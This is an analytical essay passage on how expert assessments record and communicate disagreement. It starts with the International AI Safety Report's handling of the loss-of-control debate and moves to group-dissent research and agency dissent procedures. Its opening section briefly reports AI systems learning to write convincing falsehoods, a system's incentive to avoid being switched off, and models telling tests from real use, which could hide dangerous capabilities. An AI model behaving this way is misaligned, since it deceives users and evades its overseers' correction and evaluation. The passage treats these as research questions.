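In the interim edition, some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a low-likelihood risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2025 edition describes the third group's view as a "modest-likelihood" risk. Neither edition puts a number on its term, so readers can't tell whether these experts became more worried or only the wording changed. Sherman Kent encountered the same ambiguity in 1951 with the phrase "a serious possibility."

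The 2025 edition explains the dispute much better. It divides the most discussed scenarios, in which an AI system actively undermines human control, into two questions:

- **Will AI systems become able to undermine human control?** This depends partly on the pace of progress. Bengio judges that if progress is extremely rapid, nobody can rule out such abilities within several years, and that otherwise they are unlikely in that time. Two experts could therefore disagree about loss of control only because they disagree about the pace.
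- **Would AI systems use those abilities?** They might if they were misaligned, meaning that they tended to act against the intentions of their developers and users. In one study, human raters who had too little time to check an AI system's summaries ended up training it to write more convincing falsehoods. On the other hand, training with human feedback has substantially reduced some kinds of unwanted output.

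Some researchers also rely on mathematical models based on the idea that most goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere, so a capable system would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The 2025 edition explains this idea and the main weakness of the models, which is that some key ones treat every way a system might generalise from its training as equally likely. Real developers influence what their systems learn, so the models can't show how likely the behaviour is in practice.

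The chapter ends with a list of what researchers still need to know, such as which abilities an AI system would need to escape control, and under what conditions alignment becomes easier or harder as systems improve. This list is more useful than a bare statement that experts disagree, but it doesn't identify cruxes, because it doesn't state which result would change which group's mind.

The 2026 executive summary covers this dispute in much less detail. It defines loss of control and states that current systems lack the capabilities for it but are improving in relevant areas. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous capabilities. The summary describes a split among economists over jobs, including what each side expects, but it doesn't mention that some experts find loss of control implausible. A minister who reads only the summary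 wouldn't learn that AI researchers disagree about it.

The table shows what each edition states. The 2026 rows cover the executive summary and introduction, the parts busy officials are most likely to read.

| Dispute and edition | Who is in each camp | Their reasons | Their numbers | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, 2024 | Only through the references | Given for both sides | Not given | Identifies the central question, but no test |
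| Pace, 2025 | Mostly through the references | Given, with more data | Not given | Largely settles whether scaling can continue to 2030 |
| Pace, 2026 | No camps | A possible cause for each path | "Most experts" expect some improvement | Not given |
| Loss of control, 2024 | Mostly through the references | Given for both sides | Several hundred signatories of a broader statement | Notes that no agreed method exists |
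| Loss of control, 2025 | Some signatories' employers, otherwise through the references | Given in detail | Several hundred signatories of a broader statement | Lists missing evidence |
| Loss of control, 2026 | No camps | Not given | Not given | Not given |

The signatories had endorsed a sentence urging the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority. The interim edition points out that the sentence doesn't mention loss of control. The 2025 edition describes loss of control as one of the concerns behind the sentence, and notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Either way, several hundred signatures can't show how common the view is without a count of the people who reject it.

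### Who "some researchers" are

Readers can sometimes identify the camps by following the numbered references. For the view that scaling could lead to human-level AI, the interim edition cites a paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including Sören Mindermann, the Report's scientific lead. It cites the same paper when it remarks that some leading researchers have emphasised loss-of-control scenarios. The references for the sceptical view include work by Melanie Mitchell, who studies how AI systems handle abstraction.

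So "some researchers" includes the Chair, who has the final say over the text. Under the rules, contributors' interests should be transparent, and a critic could reasonably object that someone who takes a side in the dispute also decides how the report describes it. I don't think the passages favour his side. The interim edition sets out the sceptics' case at length, stresses that catastrophic scenarios remain hypothetical, and warns that scientists' opinions can't replace research. But readers could judge this better if the text stated plainly that the Chair belongs to one of the camps it describes.

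The even-handed wording obscures how many experts hold each view. "Some experts" could mean three people or three thousand, and pairing "some" with "others" makes a fringe view look as common as a mainstream one. The writers can avoid this when they have grounds to. For example, the interim edition describes forecasts of a dramatic collapse in demand for human labour as relatively fringe among economists. For loss of control, they could have used surveys of AI researchers, though these have problems with self-selection. In his closing note to the interim edition, Bengio accepted part of this criticism and said he wanted the next edition to be more explicit, in some cases, about how compelling particular pieces of research were.

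The contributors' own disagreements are harder to find. The web page for the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* describes the interim edition as highlighting areas of "uncertainty, consensus or dissent". In both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the contributors say they still disagree on several questions, "minor and major", but they don't list the major ones there. The 2026 introduction notes only that contributors "differ on some points". Presumably they disagree about many of the same things as the rest of the field, but readers wouldn't have to guess if each chapter ended with a line on how its writers and advisers had divided. Nobody would have to sign it.

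### The missing American nominee

Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the first two editions. The United States is the only country with a nominee on the 2025 list but none on the 2026 list. The list gives no reason. American researchers still took part, and Russell and Narayanan remained senior advisers, so the change affects only the government's seat.

Readers can't tell from the list whether the US government disputed the contents, objected to the whole exercise or just didn't nominate anyone, so its absence doesn't count as a dissent. When the United States accepted the IPCC's 2018 report without endorsing its findings, it stated its position. A short public statement would have been just as useful here, since many of the companies whose systems the Report assesses are American.

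### The UN panel

The Report now has a counterpart at the United Nations, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed the 2026 edition partly because the UN panel can cover the wider social effects they left out.

In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel claims broad consensus among its members but doesn't require each of them to endorse every point. This approach falls between the IPCC's agreed text and Bengio's descriptions of where experts diverge. A member who rejects one paragraph can stay on the panel without blocking the text or writing a formal dissent. Under stricter rules, 40 people from very different countries might never finish a report.

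However, readers can't tell from this formula how much agreement there is. Suppose a report makes 40 points and each of the 40 members rejects a different one. Every point then has 39 supporters, though nobody accepts the whole report. Now suppose all the members accept 39 of the points, but 15 of them reject the last, which is about loss of control. An editor could describe either result as broad consensus. A government could rely on any point in the first report, but in the second it would need to know about the 15 before it acted on the last point. The panel could solve this by printing the number of members who endorse each point, without naming them.

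## Whether dissent makes an assessment more accurate

Publishing how many members endorse each point would show a government where a panel disagrees, but not whether the disagreement made the report more accurate. People who expect dissent to improve accuracy are usually combining two claims. The first is that disagreement during the work improves the panel's judgement, because people examine the evidence more closely when someone contradicts them. The second is that writing the disagreement down improves it, because the objectors have to build a case and the majority has to answer it. If only the first claim is true, panels should still debate the evidence, but recording the dissent would not make their assessments more accurate.

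### Groups that start out divided

Most of the experiments test the first claim. Psychologists often use a puzzle called a hidden profile, in which each member of a group holds part of the evidence and most members' parts point to a wrong answer. The group can find the right answer only by combining what its members know. Review groups can be in a similar position, as when Rao and Lindholm have watched a trial that the other eight members haven't.

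Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, analysed 135 groups of three students, who had to choose a pilot for an airline. The best of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only three of the best candidate's good points and all three bad ones, while for each weaker candidate they saw all four good points and only two bad ones. The weaker candidates therefore looked better to most students.

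The students wrote down their own choices before the researchers put them into groups. A control condition gave every member all the information.

| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
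| Control groups with full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

The second row is surprising because it suggests that an objector can help a group even when the objector is wrong. Divided groups talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available information, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. In one of the groups that began in agreement, the members compared their preferences, found that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any of the information.

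The evidence that a wrong objector helps is fragile, though. If one more of the 28 like-minded groups had found the best pilot, the difference between the first two rows would no longer have been statistically significant (p would have risen from 0.044 to about 0.11). An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in 1985 found no such benefit. Divided groups solved the puzzle 12% of the time and like-minded groups 24%. The benefit of having someone who is right is much better supported, but 16 of the 42 groups that had such a member still chose the wrong pilot.

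Schulz-Hardt and colleagues call these differences dissent, but the experiment's rules required every group to decide unanimously, and nobody refused to accept the group's decision. The result therefore supports the IPCC's practice of arguing until everyone can accept a text at least as well as it supports recording dissent in footnotes. It also suggests that having reviewers write down their own views before they meet would be an easy precaution.

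A group's agreed answer may not reflect everything its members learned from the discussion. In two experiments, groups tried to solve a murder mystery, and the researchers varied whether the majority believed that the minority were experts. When the majority believed this, their private judgements after the discussion were more accurate, but the group's public decision was not. This is a reason to collect individual judgements again at the end.

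Research on company managers is less encouraging. Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles and concluded that disagreement about strategy among top managers does harm overall. It damages their relationships and disrupts how they exchange information. Perhaps managers also disagree more when their company is failing. Managers who disagree about strategy often want different things, whereas the students all wanted the best pilot. Reviewers who disagree about how much risk is acceptable are probably more like the managers.

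### Real objectors and devil's advocates

A group in which everyone agrees could appoint a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the majority whatever they believe. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether this works as well as a real objector. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Charlan Nemeth describes a similar experiment, in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and saw preprogrammed arguments that appeared to come from other people. In some conditions, one of those people argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, and others knew the experimenter had asked for it. The arguments were identical, so any difference in the participants' thinking came from whether they believed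 the objector meant it.

In an earlier study, the devil's advocate had mainly prompted people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. In the 2001 experiment, Nemeth and colleagues counted and graded participants' solutions. Participants who faced a real minority did better than those who faced any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one whose actual opinion matched the assigned role. In a German experiment with 201 employees and managers, real differences of opinion also did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from seeking only information that supported their first choice.

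A devil's advocate can still improve a group's decisions. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that past research found groups performed better with the technique than with methods that relied on experts without structured conflict. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict than teams that discussed the problem freely. A group with a real objector should therefore let that person speak. A group without one could appoint a devil's advocate, but it shouldn't expect the same benefit.

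US intelligence agencies considered making devil's advocacy permanent after they failed to warn of the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973. According to Marchio, William Colby, the new Director of Central Intelligence, wanted a regular way to challenge the consensus. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, who worked for him, reported that one of his staff had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham then suggested that estimates which had passed unanimously year after year might include an annex with an invented dissent, labelled as artificial.

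A staff study that November found that most of the managers it consulted opposed a permanent devil's advocate. They expected the role to push people towards extreme positions, partly because everyone would know it was an act. One manager asked what policymakers should do with an objection that the agencies had no basis for accepting. A compromise proposed in February 1975 would have limited the role to a few papers, such as those on which a mistake would have very serious consequences. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it. In 1982 a review panel was still recommending that the agencies try the technique on one or two subjects.

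The trial therefore produced almost no evidence about accuracy. One later estimate used a devil's advocate, and a 1977 study reported that this had been very useful, but that is an opinion about a single estimate. The agencies now train analysts in many such techniques, but Marchio notes that nobody has scientifically tested whether they improve the analysis.

### Whether recorded dissenters turn out to be right

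If the agencies' dissents had usually proved correct, that would be a good reason to keep printing them. Finding out would require scoring old estimates. Smith, a senior CIA estimator, tried this and explains why he gave up in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969). The agencies had produced 1,200 to 1,500 estimates since 1950, containing at least 25,000 judgements. Most were so easy that a score of 95% would have meant little. He could have scored only the important judgements, but people would have disagreed about which those were.

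Many judgements also couldn't be checked, such as predictions of how other countries would respond to something the United States never did. Vague wording made estimates harder to score too. "Probably" meant a chance of about 60%, so if the event didn't happen, Smith wondered whether to mark the estimate 60% wrong. If the government had read the estimate and prevented the event, the estimate may have been right.

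Some of these difficulties are now easier to handle. Nobody can score a single 60% forecast fairly, but a large set of forecasts can show whether analysts are well calibrated, as Cooke's seed questions do for experts. In "Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence" (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes used roughly this method to score 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports and found them very well calibrated. The method works only when analysts attach a number to a checkable claim. It doesn't help with forecasts that changed the outcome, or with a dissent that rejects a judgement without offering another.

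Smith mentioned the dissenting footnotes but didn't score them, so the evidence on dissents comes mainly from well-known cases. An estimate from June 1961 put the number of operational Soviet launchers for intercontinental missiles at 50 to 100. The Air Force dissented because it thought there were about 120, and the Army and Navy dissented because they thought there were only a few. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Army and Navy were right and that the Air Force's dissent was less accurate than the main text. The State Department's later dissent on Iraq's aluminium tubes was also right, but people remember it partly for that reason, so famous cases can't show how often dissents are right.

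A dissent can be worth recording even if most dissents turn out to be wrong. If the minority is right one time in five, a reader who had put the chance that the majority is wrong at 5% should raise it to 20% on learning of a dissent. If a safeguard is justified whenever that chance is above 15%, the dissent changes the right decision from rejecting the safeguard to adopting it.

There is less evidence for the second claim, that writing a dissent improves the judgement it disputes. Some of it comes from judges. Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote the US Supreme Court's 1996 opinion that ended the Virginia Military Institute's exclusion of women. Antonin Scalia gave her a draft of his dissent early, and she later said that answering it had made her opinion better. A dissent that attacks a weak paragraph gives the writer a reason to revise it, but a more persuasive opinion isn't necessarily a more accurate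 one. Ginsburg also benefited because she saw the dissent before she had finished, which can't happen when a dissent is added as a footnote after the text is final.

### Formal dissent at the NRC and NASA

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can object to a draft document through the non-concurrence process, or to a position the agency has already adopted by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Someone who files a DPO explains in writing what is wrong with the agency's position. A manager appoints a panel to review the case, and the person who filed can propose candidates for one of its seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision. The person who filed can appeal it.

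NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions (DPOs) since 2004, an average of two to three a year. The agency had decided 24 of them, and the filer had withdrawn one. In one case, the agency set up a panel in November 2008 to consider an objection to how it was closing a long-running safety issue. The NRC's file shows a decision in May 2009 and an appeal in June. NRC (2023) revised the rules to add a faster route and new time targets.

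Dissenters have had mixed results. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, objected to the rules for keeping cracked steam generator tubes in service. In 2001 an expert subcommittee found merit in several of his concerns. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed it could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The agency rejected his case the next year. Neither decision shows who was right about the danger, and a plant can run for decades without an accident even if the risk is too high.

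A well-designed procedure also doesn't remove the fear of using it. In 2014 the NRC reported that 15% of its employees would be unwilling to file a DPO, and it found this encouraging. Utility Dive describes an internal study by Renee Pedersen, who had managed the agency's dissent programmes. Everyone who answered the study's 2016 survey of people who had used the DPO programme felt excluded from work and passed over for promotion.

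That survey doesn't show how common retaliation is. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, points out in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* that responses were voluntary and anonymous, and that fewer than a dozen people file DPOs each year. People with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. When the NRC released the study, it blacked out the response figures because so few people took part. Still, employees who hear that every respondent felt punished may not raise their next objection. In 2019 the NRC was still considering how staff should report retaliation for raising safety concerns.

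NASA set up its process after the space shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing its seven crew members. A piece of foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible, but never sent it to the managers. In its 2003 report, the accident board blamed NASA's culture as well as the foam.

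Under NASA's present rules, people who disagree with a decision can accept it, support it while still disagreeing, or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the dissenter can appeal as far as the agency's Administrator. If time is short, the two sides can present their arguments in person.

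Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recorded that they opposed flying because more foam might come off the fuel tank. They didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Michael Griffin, the Administrator, decided to launch, and the crew came home safely. Their safe return doesn't prove that O'Connor and Scolese were wrong, since a flight with a 1-in-50 chance of disaster succeeds 49 times out of 50. But unlike the managers of the 2003 Columbia flight, Griffin knew exactly what objections he was overruling.

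### Dissent as a strategy

The case for recording dissent depends on dissenters trying to get the answer right. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe people who had other aims. From the 1950s, tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway show that a few of the scientists involved later disputed the evidence on acid rain, the ozone hole and climate change. These campaigns could succeed without winning the argument, because governments would put off regulation for as long as experts seemed to disagree.

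Oreskes and Conway describe a signed dissent in a review of acid rain that the White House commissioned in the early 1980s. The physicist Fred Singer joined the panel at the White House's suggestion. His colleagues wouldn't accept his sceptical chapter on the costs and benefits of controlling pollution, so it became an appendix under his name. According to Oreskes and Conway, the panel's chair also worked with White House staff to soften the summary after the members had approved it. If so, the unsigned change was worse than the signed appendix, because readers could at least see that the appendix was Singer's view.

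Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argue in "Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt" (2015) that some dissent makes science itself worse. Climate researchers have had to spend time answering objections that they had already dealt with, and some have become afraid to state their conclusions as strongly as the evidence allows. Biddle and Leuschner consider dissent from a hypothesis harmful when four conditions hold:

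1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established scientific standards.
3. The dissenters accept more risk to the public in order to reduce the risk to producers, such as the cost of needless regulation.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The test doesn't require proof of bad faith, which is useful because sincere people can repeat a manufactured argument. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that any test of this kind can reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent, and they worry that trying to will silence legitimate critics. Scientists often disagree about which standards apply, and good dissent sometimes shows that an established standard is wrong. The test also misses some self-interested dissent. When the US Air Force exaggerated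 the Soviet bomber force, it was asking for more protection against a threat to the public, so the third condition didn't apply.

A 2025 American report shows how hard such cases are to handle. In July of that year, the US Department of Energy published a review of climate science by five researchers whom Energy Secretary Chris Wright had selected, all known for criticising mainstream conclusions. They argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide appears to do less economic damage than commonly believed. The Environmental Protection Agency cited their work when it proposed to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health and welfare.

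More than 85 scientists replied in September with a review of over 400 pages, which accused the five of selecting evidence and misrepresenting studies. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist, objected that the five had used a figure from his work to suggest that models exaggerate warming, although his study had found that past models predicted it well. The National Academies concluded the same month that the evidence for the 2009 finding had only become stronger. Some of the five researchers' points have mainstream support, including their criticism that the highest emissions scenario is implausible. But the department had put the critics in a separate group, where no colleague who disagreed with them could insist on a correction before publication.

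The CIA had a similar experience in 1976, when it let outside teams challenge its analysts on Soviet forces. According to Marchio, the two teams that examined missile accuracy and air defences worked constructively. The third, which examined the much broader question of Soviet objectives, wrote a long polemic that was promptly leaked. The narrower questions probably helped, because a claim about a missile's accuracy is easier to check than one about a government's intentions.

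### Rules for admitting a dissent

The simplest rule is to accept dissents only from members of the group. European Union law requires the European Food Safety Authority's scientific panels to act by majority and to record minority opinions. The Authority must always include these when it publishes a panel's opinion, so the majority can't leave out an objection it considers weak. The Authority controls quality earlier, when it chooses the experts and checks their financial interests.

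At least one dissent recorded under this rule proved useful. In 2010 a panel kept its safe daily limit for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member thought that recent studies raised enough doubt to make the limit temporary. The Authority cut the limit to 4 micrograms in 2015, calling it temporary, and to 0.0002 micrograms in 2023. Germany's risk assessment institute disputes the 2023 figure and proposes a limit 1,000 times higher. The member was right that the 2010 limit might not last, though they may have been wrong about the danger.

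How well a membership rule works depends on how the group chooses its members. The rule would have admitted Singer, whom the White House had suggested, and all five of the Energy Department's researchers, but it would exclude a well-informed virologist at another university. American law partly addresses this problem by requiring federal advisory committees to have a fair balance of viewpoints and to meet in public. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Energy Department had broken that law when it set up its climate group. European law also covers disagreements from outside the panels. If the Authority and another official body differ over a substantive scientific question, they must work to resolve the dispute or publish a joint document explaining it.

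Another option is to require dissents to meet a standard of evidence. This would stop some bad dissents, but in 2003 it would also have stopped Rocha, who couldn't show that the foam had damaged the wing because nobody had taken the pictures he wanted. The dissenter on bisphenol A would have struggled too, since that objection was about how much the panel didn't know. A good rule has to allow dissent from someone who can't prove that the majority is wrong but can identify the test that would settle the question.

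NASA's joint document comes closest to this. If a dissenter misreports a study, a colleague who has read it can object, and nobody has to judge anyone's motives. However, a majority could delay a dissent by refusing to agree on the facts. A review group could avoid that by setting a deadline, after which each side submits its own account. It could then admit any dissent in which the dissenter identifies the judgement they reject, gives a reason and states what evidence would change their mind. Rao and Lindholm could meet those requirements in a paragraph, but Austria would have to add a reason to its footnote on nuclear power.

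## How readers respond to recorded disagreement

Even a well-argued dissent is useless if readers misunderstand it or, as with much of the 2002 estimate on Iraq, never read it. Experiments can show whether people who do read a dissent use it, lose trust in the whole document, or pick the side they already favored.

A board that learns of an eight-to-two split should become less sure that the AI model is below the dangerous level. But it would be a mistake to treat the split as five to five, to assume the reviewers are incompetent because they differ, or to believe whichever reviewers make the launch easier.

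### "1% or 20%" and "1% to 20%"

A developer might ask two experts for the chance of a serious incident. An editor who wants a simple summary could print "1% to 20%" whether both experts gave that vague range or one answered 1% and the other 20%, which are precise but contradictory estimates.

*Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) reports three studies in which people generally preferred two sources with the same vague message to two equally believable sources whose messages conflicted. They also found the conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that conflict makes people suspect one of the sources and forces them to disagree with somebody, whereas they can agree with two vague sources and accept the uncertainty.

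However, participants strongly preferred vague sources to clashing ones only when the outcome was good. When it was bad, they split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was very probable, they preferred the clash, perhaps because it left some hope that the more optimistic source was right. Since risk assessments deal with bad outcomes, recorded disagreement may put their readers off less than it would readers of other documents. But the doubts about credibility appeared whether the outcome was good or bad.

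A later experiment makes the exception for bad outcomes look less reliable. In May 2020, 805 Australians compared hypothetical COVID-19 treatments. One treatment cured 50% of patients according to two medical experiments. The other had either vague results (35% to 65% in both experiments) or conflicting results (35% in one and 65% in the other). Participants avoided the second treatment more when its results conflicted than when they were vague, and trusted the sources less. When the figures instead described patients who would remain ill, participants still preferred the treatment with precise results to the one with conflicting results.

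The aversion to conflicting estimates may depend on comparing them directly with a vague range. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes a task in which people chose between a certain $5 and a lottery with a prize of $5 to $120. The chance of winning was given either as a vague range, such as 25% to 75%, or as two conflicting figures, such as 25% and 75%. According to *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025), people treated the vague and conflicting lotteries alike when the alternative was certain money, but overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting lottery when the alternative was an otherwise identical vague one.

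A board normally receives only one version of a report, so it may react to "1% or 20%" much as it would to "1% to 20%". This weakens the case for printing a range to avoid showing readers that the experts disagree. Like an average, a range also hides the disagreement that gives readers a reason to test which expert is right. If the experts gave two separate figures, the report should print both.

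### How insurers priced a disagreement

Insurers price uncertain losses professionally, so they are a useful comparison with the general public. *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance* (Cabantous, 2007) surveyed 78 French actuaries and found that they charged more when forecasts conflicted than when forecasts were imprecise.

An American experiment did not confirm this overall. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 insurers to imagine covering 1,000 homes, each of which would cost $100,000 in claims if severely damaged. Two risk-modelling firms had estimated the yearly chance of damage. The insurers then gave the lowest yearly premium they would charge, before administrative costs. These were the average premiums (geometric means) for a one-year contract:

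| Hazard | Both firms say 1% | Both say 0.5% to 2% | One says 0.5%, the other 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | $1,137 | $1,614 | $1,479 |
| Flood | $1,342 | $1,620 | $1,758 |
| Hurricane | $1,369 | $1,549 | $1,765 |
| All three | $1,281 | $1,596 | $1,668 |

Across all three hazards, insurers charged 4.5% more for a clash than for an agreed range, which was not a statistically significant difference. For fire, they charged significantly less for a clash. They charged more for floods and hurricanes, which fits the French result, but neither difference was significant.

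Both kinds of uncertainty, a range and a clash between estimates, raised premiums by 25% to 30% compared with an agreed 1%. Some of this increase may come from averaging, since an insurer who averages 0.5% and 2% gets 1.25%, which by itself would justify charging 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues tried to allow for this and still found a gap, but they used an expected loss of $1,125, when 1.25% of $100,000 is $1,250. This error doesn't affect the comparison between a range and a clash, since both have the same average.

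The insurers' opinions of the two firms varied more than the insurers' prices did. For fire, all the insurers considered the firms competent when both gave a risk of 1%, but only 60% did when the firms disagreed. For hurricanes, the figures were 66% and 69%. About half the insurers (52%) found it unusual that two firms had agreed on a precise hurricane risk, while 46% found disagreement unusual. Each percentage comes from fewer than 30 people, but the pattern makes sense because insurers have long records of house fires, whereas hurricane forecasts depend on which climate model a firm uses.

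AI risks are more like hurricanes in this respect. A board that knows how few laboratory trials exist may find an eight-to-two split normal and be more suspicious if all ten reviewers say 5%. A board that considers model testing routine engineering may instead decide that two of its reviewers are incompetent. A sentence on how little evidence exists, placed before the split, might therefore protect the reviewers' credibility.

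### Whether disagreement lowers trust

Much of the research on trust concerns the public. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It separates four kinds of uncertainty: disagreement, gaps in knowledge, numerical ranges and probabilities, and the general point that science may change. Most of the negative effects came from experiments on disagreement, and disagreement never had a positive effect. Numerical ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or no effect.

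Gustafson and Rice call an effect "negative" if readers believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. They excluded experiments that tested whether readers had understood the message correctly. If a report claims more agreement than exists and a dissent makes readers doubt it, the effect counts as negative even though the readers are now closer to the truth. The findings therefore don't show that reports should publish ranges and leave out dissents.

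The effects are also small on average. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles covering 62,895 people. Disagreement made readers' attitudes less favourable by 0.12 standard deviations, which would put the average reader who saw it at about the 45th percentile of those who hadn't. It did not significantly change how credible readers found the message or its source. Technical uncertainty, which includes numerical ranges, lowered attitudes by 0.15 standard deviations. On this evidence, presenting a disagreement as a range would not make readers' attitudes more favourable.

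The effect of disagreement can vary by topic, and averages can hide this. In *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested how 2,247 Americans responded to uncertainty about climate change, genetically modified food labels and machinery hazards. Disagreement had a small negative effect for climate change but none for genetically modified food.

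In "The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers" (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues report five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them run on the BBC News website. Some readers saw a single figure, such as 116,000, while others also saw a range of 17,000 to 215,000. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but a numerical range reduced their trust only slightly or not at all. Stating in words that the figure could be higher or lower reduced it more. Each range came from one source, so readers might react more strongly to two experts who contradict each other. Even so, the result counts against using phrases such as "some members disagree" when the group could give numbers.

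Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen ran a survey experiment with about 1,000 Americans for "Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy" (2014) and found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced support for environmental policy. This helps explain why the tobacco companies' manufactured doubt worked. The result shows that a few dissenters can have an influence out of proportion to their number, though not that the public should ignore minority views.

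Readers consider the dissenter's expertise. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 105 students, 110 people recruited online and 105 Australians each read 16 short news stories. In each story, a scientist made a claim and another expert called it debatable. The students rated their trust in the original scientist at 5.83 out of 10 when the critic worked in the relevant field and 6.54 when the critic worked in another. The difference ranged from 0.26 to 0.39 standard deviations across the three samples.

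The critic's motives mattered much less. Some critics had a vested interest, such as a job with a producer of weight-loss pills. This made a small difference to the students, but in the other two samples it had no significant overall effect on trust in the original scientist or belief in the claim. The Australians did notice the motive, since they trusted a critic less when the critic had a vested interest (3.96 against 4.95).

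This casts some doubt on the argument that readers can allow for the US Air Force's interests once they see its name on a dissent. Intelligence officials may do better, because they know the agencies much better than newspaper readers know a professor. Still, a report for a wider audience probably needs to explain what the dissenter stands to gain and how that could have affected the judgement. The critics in the experiments also gave no reasons, which is an important omission because Rao and Lindholm would give theirs. And since every story included a critic, the experiments can't show how much disagreement reduces trust compared with no disagreement.

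### When readers misjudge the split

Readers who are told how many experts take each side of a question may not use that information. In Derek Koehler's "Can journalistic 'false balance' distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?" (2016), all participants saw how many experts on a panel favoured each side. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side distinguished less clearly between questions on which the experts largely agreed and questions that divided them. Even where there was strong consensus, they were less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy.

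A named dissent can also make the two sides look evenly matched, even when the count is at the top of the page. This happens if the eight reviewers get one paragraph and Rao and Lindholm get another beside it. But if the dissent moves to the back, some readers will again never reach it. It may be better to describe the split in a single paragraph that starts with the count, rather than give each side its own.

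When no opposing comments are shown, stating the share of experts who agree can correct readers' mistaken impressions of expert agreement. In a 2015 study of 1,104 Americans, Sander van der Linden and colleagues told readers that 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. Readers' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 13 percentage points.

Counts can mislead too, because ten people who repeat one source provide less evidence than ten who investigated separately. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments on why people find repeated and independent claims equally convincing. The researchers suspected that people assume different experts share data or methods. When they made clear that the experts had used independent data, participants gave real consensus more weight.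 Rao and Lindholm watched the same trial, so their judgments are not fully independent evidence. The same is true of the eight if they all relied on the same written test scores.

Readers may also give too much weight to confidence. *Aggregating imprecise or conflicting beliefs* (Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker, 2012) reports two experiments in which people gave extra weight to advisers who expressed certainty. If the majority writes "probably not, though we have few data" and the minority writes "yes", the minority gains an unearned advantage. Asking both sides for a probability and a confidence level on the same scale would make this less likely.

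Some readers take disagreement as a loss of knowledge. *How the public and scientists perceive advancement of knowledge* reports that when two new studies strongly conflicted, a noticeable share of the public thought "we know less" than before. Scientists who saw the same scenarios were less likely to think that nothing new had been learned. Pointing out the sample sizes, or differences that might explain the conflict, didn't change the public's view, so a short explanation may not remove all the harm from a disagreement.

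### Regulators and company boards

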